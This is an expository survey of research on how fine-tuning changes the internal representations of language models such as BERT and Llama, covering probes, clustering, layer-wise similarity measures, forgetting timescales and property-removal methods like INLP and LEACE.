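The test set had only 457 prepositions, so the gain from training on roles is about four more correct answers. Training the probe repeatedly on the untuned model already gave a standard deviation of 0.4 points. The loss from training on tagging is about 21 answers, which is much less likely to be noise. The versions also differed in more than their training label, because the tagging data came from a different collection of texts and had about four times as many labelled examples.

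This result suggests that fine-tuning on the sentiment of restaurant reviews would bring ramen and pizza reviews closer together, because a good review of either dish has the same label. Fine-tuning on star ratings should help a sentiment probe, as role labels helped the function probe. The result doesn't settle how far a property can decline when training gives no reason to keep it. In this case, the probe still identified 83.2% of the functions.

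### What the words cluster by

DirectProbe uses the labels to build its clusters, so it can't show which properties dominate the arrangement of the vectors. Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2022), in *On the Transformation of Latent Space in Fine-Tuned NLP Models*, clustered the vectors without labels. They ran the training texts through a model and collected the vector of every word at every layer. In each layer, they started with each vector as its own cluster and repeatedly merged the two clusters that would add least to the variation within clusters, until 600 remained.

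They compared the clusters with known categories only afterward. A cluster matched a part of speech, such as past-tense verbs, if at least 95% of its words belonged to that part of speech. To avoid accidental matches, they counted only clusters with more than five different words.

In untuned BERT, at most 23% of the clusters in any layer matched a part of speech. After fine-tuning on part-of-speech tagging, more than 80% of the clusters in the final layers did, compared with fewer than 5% after fine-tuning on the sentiment of film reviews. Both fine-tuned models started from the same weights, so the difference between them comes from the training label and the training texts.

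A probe might still find parts of speech despite the 5% figure, because clustering depends on the largest differences between vectors, while a probe can use small ones. In the dish-probe example, the probe identified every dish correctly, even though the four reviews would cluster by sentiment and no cluster would match a dish.

For sentiment, Durrani and colleagues called a cluster positive if at least 95% of its words came from sentences labelled positive, and defined negative clusters in the same way. They found no such clusters in untuned BERT, but many in the final layers after sentiment training. Each occurrence of a word has its own vector, so a positive cluster can include occurrences of a neutral word such as "film" from positive sentences. The clustered sentences were also used for fine-tuning, so the clusters might be less clear-cut on new reviews.

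Durrani and colleagues chose the five negative clusters whose words were best at changing the model's predictions. They put these words, one at a time, in front of sentences that BERT had classified as positive. The prediction changed to negative 41% to 44% of the time, depending on the layer the clusters came from. Some of these changes are unsurprising, because a word such as "awful" at the start of a review is evidence of a negative opinion.

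Training a model to tell hateful posts from harmless ones produced similar clusters, but training it to tell whether one sentence follows from another did not. A likely reason is that no word by itself indicates that one sentence follows from another. "Awful" makes a review more likely to be negative whatever the other words are, but its effect on whether a sentence follows depends on the other sentence.

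Computer code shows the same dependence on the training label, but less strongly. Sharma, Pungliya and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models*, sorted the final-layer vectors of CodeBERT, a version of BERT for programming languages, into 350 clusters. They counted how many consisted at least 90% of one syntactic category, such as comparison operators:

| Training label | Clusters that match a syntactic category |
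|---|---|
| None (pretrained only) | 328 |
| Syntactic category of each token | 341 |
| Whether the program compiles | 306 |
| Programming language | 295 |

More clusters matched a syntactic category after training on syntax, and fewer did after training on either label for a whole program. The drops were much smaller than for parts of speech in BERT. One reason may be that a symbol such as "==" has the same syntactic category almost everywhere, so any cluster of similar symbols will match. The share of clusters whose words began with the same letters fell more, from 32.9% to 12.3% after training on the programming-language label.

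Durrani and colleagues needed 400 gigabytes of memory to cluster 250,000 vectors because their method compares every pair. In *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026) avoid comparing every pair by learning a fixed list of typical vectors and assigning each new vector to one of them.

### From the lower layers to the upper ones

Most of these figures describe the last layer or the last few. Durrani and colleagues compared each layer's clusters before and after sentiment training to see how the change depended on depth. In BERT and the multilingual model XLM-RoBERTa, many clusters in the lower layers had a close match in the untuned model. The number of matches fell towards the upper layers, reaching almost zero at the top. Clusters for parts of speech remained mainly in the lower and middle layers, while clusters for positive and negative sentiment appeared in the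 upper ones.

Fine-tuning changed even the word embeddings that enter the first layer, where only 52% of BERT's clusters and 46% of XLM-RoBERTa's had a match. The 95% rule is strict, so some of the unmatched clusters may have lost or gained only a few words.

ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, was an exception. Its clusters resembled those of the untuned model only in the first two or three layers, and positive and negative clusters appeared from the third layer on. Across all layers, the share of clusters that matched a category of meaning, such as colours or months, fell from 27.3% to 5.3%, compared with a drop from 23.5% to 17.0% in BERT.

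Fine-tuning can adapt BERT's top layers to sentiment while leaving the bottom ones nearly unchanged. ALBERT uses the same weights in every layer, so any weight change that helps near the output also changes the computation near the input.

Zhou and Srikumar found a similar gradient across BERT's layers when they tracked the centres of the part-of-speech clusters. In a two-dimensional projection, the centres' movements spanned about 4 by 6 units in the second layer and 25 by 20 in the twelfth. Most centres in the lower layers moved in nearly the same direction, which hardly separated them, while those in the upper layers moved in different directions.

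These results don't explain why fine-tuning changes the upper layers more. Part of the reason may be that changes accumulate from layer to layer. The vector in layer 1 reflects changes to the embeddings and one layer of weights, while the vector in layer 12 reflects changes to the embeddings and all twelve layers. The upper vectors could therefore move further even if training changed every layer's weights by the same amount.

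Zhou and Srikumar nevertheless describe the change in the upper layers as slight, because the distances between labels before and after fine-tuning had a correlation above 0.5. That description is generous, since at a correlation of 0.5 the old distances account for only a quarter of the variance in the new ones. The result does show that fine-tuning adapts the original arrangement rather than replacing it with an unrelated one.

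### The same pattern in larger models

Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024), in *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, compared fine-tuning with few-shot prompting, which puts solved examples in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. They looked for clusters in the vectors of Llama and Mistral models with 7 to 70 billion weights as the models answered multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects with the letter A, B, C or D.

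Four or five large clusters formed in the second half of the fine-tuned networks, each dominated by one answer letter. In Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, these clusters contained more than 70% of the questions between layers 20 and 30, and over 90% of the questions in them had their cluster's most common answer letter. With five solved examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning, a single cluster with mixed answer letters held 70% of the questions in the last layers, although the researchers had chosen the amount of fine-tuning so that both methods gave similar accuracy.

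Few-shot prompting had its clearest effect on the early layers, where the questions formed clusters by subject. Fine-tuning produced no such clusters there. Two versions of a model can therefore answer with similar accuracy even when their vectors are arranged quite differently. The arrangements differed less in Llama 3 with 70 billion weights, where prompting also produced large clusters by answer letter.

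Doimo and colleagues looked for where fine-tuning changed the models most by checking what share of each question's nearest neighbours stayed the same. In the 8-billion-weight Llama 3, the share fell from about 50% to 30% between layers 13 and 17 and stayed low after that.

Another common measure is centred kernel alignment, or CKA. Let each row of A be a text's vector before fine-tuning, minus the average vector, and let B contain the same for the vectors after fine-tuning. Then

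CKA = ‖AᵀB‖² / (‖AᵀA‖ ‖BᵀB‖)

where the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The result is 1 if the texts keep the same arrangement, even if the whole arrangement has been rotated or enlarged, and lower if texts have moved relative to one another.

Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, used CKA to measure how fine-tuning changed four language models with 124 million to 7 billion weights. They fine-tuned each model on sentiment, question answering and translation, using two datasets per task. The largest changes were always in roughly the last tenth of the layers, where CKA was about 0.7 to 0.9. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) gives an example in which the largest change was in the third-to-last layer. The pattern across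 layers was almost identical in three separate training runs.

The size of the change also depends on the label. *SliceFine* (2025) reports that the last layer stayed close to the original when a model learned to recognise paraphrases. It changed more when the model learned to classify sentiment or judge whether a sentence is grammatical, especially if the method trained more weights. A pretrained model may already arrange texts by meaning in a way that suits recognising paraphrases, while sentiment requires a division that cuts across topics.

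### How much change depends on the measure

Other measures can make the change look even smaller than a CKA of 0.8 does. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on four tasks and compared each token's vector before and after. The average cosine similarity was at least 0.96 in all three layers tested, which suggests that the vectors barely changed.

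Chopra then passed the same vectors through a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each vector as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. The similarity between these combinations fell as low as 0.557, in layer 22, after the model was trained to predict whether one sentence follows from another.

A small example shows how both figures can be right. The vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.99 because they share a large first entry. If every text has a 10 there, that entry doesn't distinguish them. Setting it to 0 gives (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which have a similarity of 0. The autoencoder Chopra used may also exaggerate the change, because it was trained on the original model and its directions may fit the fine-tuned vectors less well.

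A high cosine similarity between a text's vectors before and after fine-tuning is therefore poor evidence that fine-tuning preserved a particular property. The distance between ramen and pizza reviews could halve even if each review's new vector had a similarity of 0.99 with its old one.

### The layers that change most are not always the most important

Even if fine-tuning changes the last layers most, those layers may not contribute most to the new task. Li and colleagues tested this by estimating how much each connection between components of the fine-tuned models matters. For sentiment, they hid the words that revealed the writer's opinion, then estimated how much the correct label's lead over the wrong one would shrink if a single connection carried its signal from the altered text instead of the original. This method, edge attribution patching, uses gradients to estimate each connection's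 effect without testing the connections one by one.

The 400 highest-scoring connections were enough to preserve at least 90% of the original performance. To check the estimates, Li and colleagues replaced the signals on all 400 at once. On Yelp sentiment, performance fell by 81% to 85%, compared with 58% to 61% for 400 randomly chosen connections. The high-scoring connections therefore matter more than average, though random ones also matter a good deal.

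These important connections were concentrated in a few layers, often not the ones where attention had changed most. Li and colleagues conclude that the size of an internal change is only weakly related to its importance for the output. This is plausible because a component that detected negation before fine-tuning may be essential to the sentiment classifier without having changed, and a large change in a late layer may mostly increase the distance between reviews that the model could already tell apart.

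Li and colleagues also found that after training on Yelp sentiment, Llama-3.2-1B scored 52% higher than the untuned model on film-review sentiment and 82% lower on one question-answering dataset. This resembles the preposition experiment, where a related label helped and an opposing one hurt. However, a model's answers are weaker evidence about its vectors than a probe's results, because a model trained to name sentiments may answer badly even if its vectors still contain the information it needs.

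Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on sentiment while freezing the components that were important to both sentiment and question answering. The model's question-answering score was 42% higher than after ordinary fine-tuning, so some of the damage from ordinary fine-tuning came from changes to those shared components.

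## Is information lost when fine-tuning gives no reason to keep it?

Fine-tuning may remove information that doesn't help predict the new label, such as the dish in a restaurant review, or it may leave that information in the vectors unused. Studies that probed models before and after fine-tuning seem to disagree about how much of it survives.

### Small losses in token vectors

Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020), in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, fine-tuned BERT separately on three tasks. MNLI asks whether one sentence follows from another, SQuAD asks for the answer to a question in a passage, and parsing asks which words in a sentence depend on which. The researchers then froze each model and trained small neural networks on its token vectors to predict eight linguistic properties. These are the F-scores for four of them:

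| Property | Before fine-tuning | Change after MNLI | Change after SQuAD | Change after parsing | Change with random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.53 | −0.17 | −1.52 | −0.22 | −13.61 |
| Type of phrase | 84.35 | −2.18 | +0.08 | +4.35 | −12.88 |
| Who did what to whom | 92.87 | −0.36 | −2.90 | −0.50 | −15.04 |
| Relation between two nouns | 79.50 | −0.75 | −0.37 | −2.53 | −40.53 |

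No score on the eight properties fell by more than 2.9 points after fine-tuning. Merchant and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning does not cause catastrophic forgetting, the drastic loss of what a network learned earlier.

The choice of texts may have made the losses look smaller. Merchant and colleagues also measured how much fine-tuning changed the similarities between token vectors. The change was much larger for texts like those used in fine-tuning than for Wikipedia sentences. The probes, however, used sentences from other collections. If a model were fine-tuned on the sentiment of restaurant reviews, a dish probe might therefore show a larger loss on restaurant reviews than on encyclopaedia articles.

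### Larger losses in sentence vectors

Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues (2020), in *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*, fine-tuned BERT and two related models, RoBERTa and ALBERT. One training label was the sentiment of film reviews, and another was whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable. They trained linear probes on one vector per sentence, either the CLS vector or the average of all token vectors. One probe had to detect sentences with two neighbouring words swapped, such as "The was ramen wonderful". The table shows how its accuracy changed, in percentage points, averaged over layers 7 to 12:

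| Model | Sentiment, CLS vector | Sentiment, average | Acceptability, CLS vector | Acceptability, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −4.63 | −3.24 | +4.73 | +1.45 |
| RoBERTa | −7.22 | −4.87 | +5.35 | +1.74 |
| ALBERT | −5.15 | −2.73 | +3.39 | +0.66 |

Swapping two words usually makes a sentence ungrammatical but rarely changes its sentiment, so these changes go in the expected direction. Most of the gain from acceptability training disappeared when the probe used the average of the token vectors instead of the CLS vector. The fine-tuned CLS vector was also not significantly better than the average of the untuned model's token vectors, so the information was already in the model.

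Attention helps to explain the gain. Mosbach and colleagues measured how widely the CLS token spreads its attention using the entropy −Σ aᵢ log aᵢ, where aᵢ is the share that goes to token i. Entropy is 0 if one token gets all the attention and 1.39 if four tokens get equal shares. Fine-tuning RoBERTa on acceptability with a CLS head greatly increased the entropy in the last three layers, which means that the CLS token drew on more of the sentence. The entropy changed little when the head used the average of the token vectors instead.

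This doesn't explain the losses after sentiment training, because the average vectors lost information about word order too. Mosbach and colleagues say their probes can't show whether fine-tuning removed the information or only made it impossible to extract with a linear probe.

### Does the disagreement disappear?

After sentiment training, fewer than 5% of the clusters that Durrani and colleagues found in BERT's final layers matched a part of speech. Merchant and colleagues measured only small losses, but the two results may be compatible because the clusters, unlike a probe, depend mostly on the largest differences between representations. The clustering method uses squared distances, so a difference ten times as large counts a hundred times as much.

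Suppose the sentiment entry of h is positive for good reviews and negative for bad ones, and the dish entry is positive for ramen and negative for pizza. Unrelated factors add normally distributed variation with a standard deviation of 0.5 to the dish entry. Fine-tuning could then have either of these effects:

| | Sentiment entry | Dish entry | Dish's share of the variance | Accuracy of a linear dish probe |
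|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | ±1 | ±1 | 44% | 98% |
| Sentiment stretched | ±5 | ±1 | 4% | 98% |
| Sentiment stretched, dish shrunk | ±5 | ±0.25 | 0.2% | 69% |

The reviews would cluster by sentiment in both of the last two rows, but information about the dish becomes harder to extract only in the last row. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) shows that the share of variance a property explains is a poor guide to how well a network computes it. The paper describes a network that learned to output an easy property and a hard one, both with perfect accuracy on new data, but the share of variance each explains still depends on factors such as its complexity and when the network learned it.

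Stretching of sentiment differences during fine-tuning could explain why BERT's grammatical clusters vanish while probes still work, but not why linear probes sometimes fail too. In *How transfer learning impacts linguistic knowledge in deep NLP models?*, Durrani, Sajjad and Dalvi (2021) trained linear probes on every layer of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet to identify parts of speech and types of phrase. After fine-tuning, BERT mostly kept this information up to layer 9, but there was a clear drop in higher layers when the task was sentiment. In the other two models, the decline began around layer 5, and accuracy fell by more than 35% in RoBERTa and 70% in XLNet.

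The same study also ranked the individual units from all layers by how much they helped to identify parts of speech. The table gives the accuracy of probes that used only the most or least helpful 5%, which is about 500 units:

| Model | Most helpful, before | Most helpful, after sentiment training | Least helpful, before | Least helpful, after sentiment training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 96.0% | 95.9% | 94.9% | 94.2% |
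| RoBERTa | 96.7% | 95.6% | 95.3% | 60.4% |
| XLNet | 96.5% | 95.0% | 91.2% | 35.2% |

Before fine-tuning, even the least helpful units were enough to identify most parts of speech. Afterwards, RoBERTa and XLNet had lost little of this information overall, but it was in fewer units and mainly in the lower layers. The vectors near the classifier head had lost a lot of it.

A middle layer can also lose information. *On the Evolution of Syntactic Information Encoded by BERT's Contextualized Representations* (Pérez-Mayos, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) tested BERT's seventh layer repeatedly during fine-tuning. The probe was a linear map trained to make the distance between two words' vectors match the words' distance in the sentence's grammatical tree. Fine-tuning on parsing improved the match, but fine-tuning on part-of-speech tagging steadily worsened it, probably because neighbouring words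 are usually enough to choose the right tag.

Pérez-Mayos and colleagues say that their results contradict the claim that fine-tuning is conservative. For three tasks that depend more on meaning, though, the size of the loss depended on the measure. When the model learned to label who did what to whom, the share of correctly recovered links in the tree soon fell by about 12 points, but the rank order of the distances between words stayed stable. Both can happen because the tree is recovered by choosing the shortest links. If two competing links have lengths 1.0 and 1.1, a small change in those lengths can reverse the choice.

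Training on scrambled text is a more extreme case, since it removes most of the reason to represent grammar. *Linking artificial and human neural representations of language* (2019) reports that BERT lost much, but not all, of its information about grammar after such training.

Separating large differences from extractable ones therefore reduces the disagreement but does not fully resolve it. Fine-tuning can make an unneeded property harder to extract, and how much harder depends on the model, the layer, the pooling and the training label.

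### Output changes before representations

Most of these studies compare a model before and after a fixed amount of training. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) tracked the loss of information over up to ten million steps. They trained small transformers on an artificial grammar, so they knew each sequence's hidden structure exactly.

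In the main experiment, the grammar generates a sequence by replacing one symbol with two, then each of those with two more, until there are 16 tokens. Each symbol has six possible replacement pairs, called synonyms. For example, A might become BC or DE. Either pair shows that the hidden symbol is A, which helps to predict the rest of the sequence.

Luo and colleagues then deleted half of the rules at every level and continued training on sequences from the remaining grammar. For instance, if they deleted the rule that turns A into DE, the model had to stop producing DE for A. Nothing in the new data rewarded the model for still treating DE as a form of A.

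They measured the two effects separately. For the output, they counted how often generated sequences used deleted rules. For the representation, they replaced a kept synonym in a sequence x with a deleted one to get x′, and compared the hidden vectors:

q = average of (1/d) ĥ(x) · ĥ(x′)

where d is the number of entries and ĥ is the hidden vector after standardising each entry. If q is close to 1, the model represents the two synonyms in almost the same way.

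The share of deleted rules in the output soon fell from one half to nearly zero, but q stayed close to 1 for orders of magnitude more steps before drifting down towards its value for pairs with different meanings. Luo and colleagues also trained a linear probe to identify hidden symbols using only kept rules, then tested it on deleted ones. The probe remained accurate long after the model had stopped generating those rules.

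Some trace of the deleted rules may have remained despite the later decline. Both measures test whether a deleted synonym still has the same representation as a kept one. A new probe trained on the deleted synonyms might have found them along another direction.

Retraining on the full grammar further suggests that information was really lost. Between the early change in output and the later drift, the model relearned the deleted rules above the lowest level faster than a new network learned them. After the drift, it was faster only on rules at the highest level. But relearning had already begun to slow while the linear probe was still almost perfectly accurate, so slow relearning alone doesn't prove that a representation has been lost.

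### A steady push and a random walk

The output changes quickly because the training data push it in a consistent direction. Averaged over many texts, the gradient with respect to the scores is the difference between the model's current probabilities and the new data's probabilities. The model generates deleted rules too often until that difference is small.

For a rule at level ℓ, with k synonyms kept per symbol, the theory gives a difference that shrinks roughly as k^(−ℓ/2), because each round of replacement dilutes the rule's effect on any single token. The time to suppress the rule should therefore grow as k^(ℓ/2). With k = 3, suppressing the top level should take 5.2 times as long as suppressing the bottom one, and the measured curves fit this pattern. But the derivation justifies this scaling only for the bottom level, and Luo and colleagues leave open why it works for the others.

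They attribute the slow change to noise. Each training step uses a small random sample of sequences, so the weights keep moving even when the average gradient no longer has much effect on the deleted rules. The Adam optimizer moves each weight by about the learning rate η per step. After t steps, a weight has moved about ηt if its direction stayed the same, but only about η√t if its direction varied randomly.

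With a learning rate (η) of 0.0001, a weight needs about 100 steps to move 0.01 under a steady push, but about 10,000 steps in a random walk. Tripling the learning rate makes the steady change three times as fast and the random change nine times as fast. Luo and colleagues found this difference at three learning rates, where the time until the output changed was proportional to 1/η and the time until the representations changed was proportional to 1/η².

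They also changed the loss so that it stopped lowering the scores of tokens that already scored very low. The representations still declined at the same rate, so continued pressure against the deleted rules wasn't the cause.

Weight decay can speed up the decline. In addition to the update from the loss, it multiplies each weight by 1 − ηλ at every step, where λ is its strength, so the weights shrink substantially after about 1/(ηλ) steps. If this happens before the random walk has erased the representations, weight decay determines when they disappear. Pulling the weights towards their pretrained values slowed the decline and, when the pull was strong enough, preserved the representations throughout the experiment. Neither change affected how quickly the model stopped generating deleted rules.

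Weight decay probably doesn't explain the losses that Mosbach and colleagues found after sentiment training. They used a learning rate of 0.00002 and a weight decay of 0.01. At those settings, weight decay alone would take about five million steps to shrink the weights to 37% of their original size. One pass over about 67,000 sentences in batches of 32 takes only about 2,100 steps.

Training on a new label may damage a representation more directly. Luo and colleagues' main experiment only narrowed the data for a task the model already performed. Sentiment training introduces a different loss function, whose gradient may consistently change weights that the network also uses to represent word order. This could also explain the lost information in the preposition experiment, after BERT learned to give all prepositions the same tag.

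### From French to English

Luo and colleagues repeated the test with a language model with 34 million weights, pretrained on documents that switched randomly between English and French sentences. They then fine-tuned it on English alone. The model had almost stopped generating French well before step 100 of fine-tuning.

To test the French representations, the researchers shuffled the middle words of French sentences and compared the vectors before and after shuffling. A model that processes a sentence's structure should give the two versions different vectors. The vectors became much more similar only after about 100 steps. The model recovered its French quickly if the researchers added French texts again before that point, but much more slowly if they did so later. Results were similar for English and Turkish, although these languages have less structure in common. In language models for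 computer code with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, the two timescales separated only in some cases.

The delay was much shorter for French than for the artificial grammar. An ordinary fine-tuning run may take thousands of steps, so the representations may sometimes change before it ends.

### When the answer changes more than the text vectors

A model's answers may also improve or worsen while a probe's accuracy barely changes. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared six pretrained models, each with 4 to 12 billion weights, with versions that had gone through post-training, the further training that turns a language model into an assistant. In the main task, the models judged whether a person or an AI had written German chat messages, newspaper passages and textbook summaries.

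Laubrock measured accuracy as d′. A value of 0 is chance, and a value of 1 means an AI text gets a higher "AI" score than a human text in about 76% of pairs. Negative values mean human texts tend to get the higher score. Linear probes had median values of 1.35 for chats, 2.66 for newspaper passages and 3.70 for summaries. The models' own answers often had values near or below 0, and post-training lowered their d′ by 0.34 on average.

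Laubrock then trained probes on one version of each model and tested them on the other. At the tokens of the text itself, switching versions lowered the probes' scores by at most 0.15 on average at any depth. At the last token of the prompt, where the model forms its answer, it lowered them by 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of the network. Many probes for the newspaper passages and summaries had the highest measurable score, which could hide small losses. The chat results are more informative because those probes scored below that maximum, and their largest loss at the text tokens was 0.16.

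New probes trained on the post-trained models could still identify authorship at the last token, though in four of the six models they did worse than before on at least one kind of text. Post-training therefore changed the direction that indicated authorship and, in some models, made authorship harder to extract.

Post-training had the opposite effect on the answers when the models judged negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." The highest measurable d′ in this test was 4.54:

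| Model | Probe, before | Probe, after | Answers, before | Answers, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 4.31 | 4.54 | 3.80 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |

Before post-training, Apertus's answers tended to rank false statements above true ones, even though a linear probe separated the two perfectly. The vectors contained the information needed for the right answer, but the model didn't use it correctly.

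However, fine-tuning sometimes changed the text vectors. Laubrock copied OLMo 2's vectors for the negated statements from layer 12 of the fine-tuned version into the original model. This alone produced 82% of the improvement in its answers, so fine-tuning had changed how the model represented the statements themselves. Probes that scored perfectly both before and after fine-tuning couldn't have detected this change.

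Laubrock also fine-tuned OLMo 2 on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with or without about 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of who wrote a news article. Adding the judgments raised the d′ of the model's answers on new news articles from −0.30 to 4.28. After the same training, its answers on chat messages had a d′ of −0.58, although a probe still reached 1.32, close to its 1.42 before training. The features that mark AI-written news tended to indicate the wrong author in chats. The model's answers on individual chats closely tracked the outputs of a probe trained on news, which suggests that fine-tuning had taught it to use those features everywhere.

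### Inferring absence from behaviour

If a model's output doesn't mention a property, that is therefore only weak evidence that its vectors lack it. Luo and colleagues raise the same problem for safety training, since a model that no longer shows an unwanted behaviour may still have the representations that produced it.

A better behavioural test uses a task that requires the property but doesn't require the model to report it. When Luo and colleagues gave their model the first half of a sequence containing deleted rules, it rarely used deleted rules in the second half. But it usually chose a second half that fitted the first, which required it to identify the hidden symbol behind the deleted rules. For restaurant reviews, one could test whether "cold" lowers the predicted sentiment for ramen but not for beer. If it does, the network still distinguishes the two somewhere, even if it can no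 longer output the name of either one.

Failing this kind of test would still not prove that the information is gone, because the network might contain it without using it for that task. Researchers would also need to train new probes on the fine-tuned model, at several layers and with more than one way of pooling the tokens. If all of these fail where the same kinds of probes succeeded before fine-tuning, that is good evidence the property has become harder to extract.

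## How can one tell whether the network uses what a probe finds?

A probe can find information that the network does not use. To test whether the network uses a property, researchers change that property in the vector, keep the rest of the vector the same, run the rest of the network and see whether the output changes. For example, if changing the dish encoded in a review's vector changes the predicted sentiment, the network uses information about the dish.

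For a linear classifier head, simple arithmetic gives the answer. Moving h by an amount a along a direction v of length 1 changes the gap between the two scores by

a (w_positive − w_negative) · v

Suppose the head's rows are (1, 0.2) and (−1, −0.2), and the second entry of h is 1 for ramen and −1 for pizza. A mildly positive ramen review with h = (0.5, 1) gets a probability of 0.80 for "positive". Changing the second entry to −1 lowers the probability to 0.65.

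This formula doesn't cover the encoder, which may use information about the dish in an earlier layer to work out whether "cold" is a complaint. The layers that follow are not linear, so to test this, researchers have to edit the vector at that layer and run the rest of the network. It is hard to make an edit that changes only the information about the dish.

### Projecting a property out

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection, or INLP, to keep classifiers from using attributes such as gender. It removes the direction that a linear probe relies on. If w contains the weights of a probe for a property with two values, the edited vector is

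Ph = h − ((w · h) / (w · w)) w

Take h = (1, 2, 1) and w = (0, 3, 4). Then w · h = 10 and w · w = 25, so the projection subtracts 0.4 × (0, 3, 4) from h and gives (1, 0.8, −0.6). The probe's weighted sum is now 3 × 0.8 − 4 × 0.6 = 0. The projection makes this sum 0 for every text, so the probe can no longer distinguish between texts. The first entry hasn't changed because the probe gave it no weight.

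A probe for a property with more values has several rows of weights. If V contains these rows and they are independent, the projection that removes all their directions is

P = I − Vᵀ(VVᵀ)⁻¹V

where I is the identity matrix. After one projection, a new probe can often find the property along another direction, so INLP repeats the process:

1. Train a linear probe for the property.
2. Project its directions out of all the vectors.
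3. Train a new probe on the projected vectors.
4. Continue until a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common value.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested 35 rounds on embeddings of words with a strong male or female association. A linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small nonlinear network was still 85.0% accurate.

They concluded that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions. However, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, 2022) found that a single projection, along the difference between the two groups' average vectors, blocked linear probes about as well as INLP and disturbed the remaining information less. The number of rounds INLP needs is therefore a poor measure of how many directions a property occupies.

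### Comparing removal with random damage

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used INLP to test what BERT relies on when it predicts words. They removed one linguistic property at a time from the token vectors in the last layer and measured how often the model still predicted the correct word.

Almost any damage to a vector can lower accuracy, so they added two controls. One removed the same number of directions, chosen at random. The other supplied the correct value of the property as an extra input and retrained the output layer. If this restores the accuracy, the loss of the property can explain the drop.

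BERT could see the words it had to predict, and its accuracy was about 94% before any removal:

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy, with guessing in brackets (%) | Words correct after removal (%) | After random removal (%) | After returning the property (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical link to another word | 738 | 76.0 (11.4) | 7.1 | 12.3 | 73.8 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 585 | 89.5 (13.2) | 12.3 | 56.5 | 92.7 |
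| Part of speech, 12 tags | 264 | 92.3 (31.8) | 61.9 | 89.7 | 97.3 |
| Type of name | 133 | 93.5 (86.1) | 83.1 | 92.6 | 96.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 (59.3) | 94.2 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 (58.5) | 94.3 | 93.9 | 96.9 |

The probes detected the starts and ends of phrases well, but removing this information did not make word prediction worse. The output layer therefore doesn't seem to use it.

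Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between a probe's accuracy and the property's importance. With only six properties, though, a correlation would have to be very strong to be statistically significant. The results for phrase boundaries are better evidence that a high probe score doesn't mean the network uses the property.

BERT may still use phrase boundaries in earlier layers. When the researchers hid the words to be predicted and edited one layer at a time, removing phrase boundaries did the most damage in layers 5 to 7. Later layers can also rebuild what an edit removes. With the words visible, removing the 12 part-of-speech tags from one of the first seven layers lowered a probe's accuracy in later layers by only 6 to 13 points.

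A property can also matter much more for some words than for others, which an average doesn't show. Removing the 12 tags from the last layer lowered accuracy on hidden conjunctions from 78.0% to 4.3%, but accuracy on hidden nouns only from 42.9% to 34.3%. In one case, the model replaced "and" with "rotate".

Other edits show that probes sometimes do find information the network uses. Belinkov describes a 2018 experiment in which Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe's gradient to adjust a language model's vectors. The probe predicted whether a verb should be singular or plural, and after the adjustment the model did better on sentences that test this choice.

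### The smallest edit that defeats every linear probe

Belrose and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that no linear probe for a property can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess if and only if the average vector is the same for every value of that property. This holds for all convex losses, including cross-entropy.

If the average vectors for ramen and pizza reviews are equal, a linear probe has no basis for telling the dishes apart. Replacing each review's vector with the average for its dish would leave the probe's average score for each dish unchanged. Because the loss is convex, removing the spread around those scores can't raise the average loss. The probe's loss on the real reviews therefore can't be lower than its loss on the two averages, which are indistinguishable when they are equal.

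LEACE makes the averages equal with the smallest possible change in mean squared distance. It rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in all directions, finds the part correlated with the property, converts that part back to the original scale and subtracts it. For a property with two values, this reduces to

r(h) = h − δ · (δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)

where δ is the difference between the two average vectors, μ is the overall average and Σ is the covariance matrix of h. Every vector moves along δ, and the fraction determines how far. In the earlier dish-probe example, where the dish entry was 0.1 or −0.1, LEACE sets this entry to 0 and leaves the sentiment entry unchanged.

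When Belrose and colleagues repeated the BERT experiment with 18 part-of-speech tags, INLP removed 360 dimensions without fully hiding the tags, whereas LEACE removed 17. INLP affected word prediction most in layer 6, but LEACE affected it most in layer 11. The layer where BERT appeared to use the information most therefore depended on the removal method.

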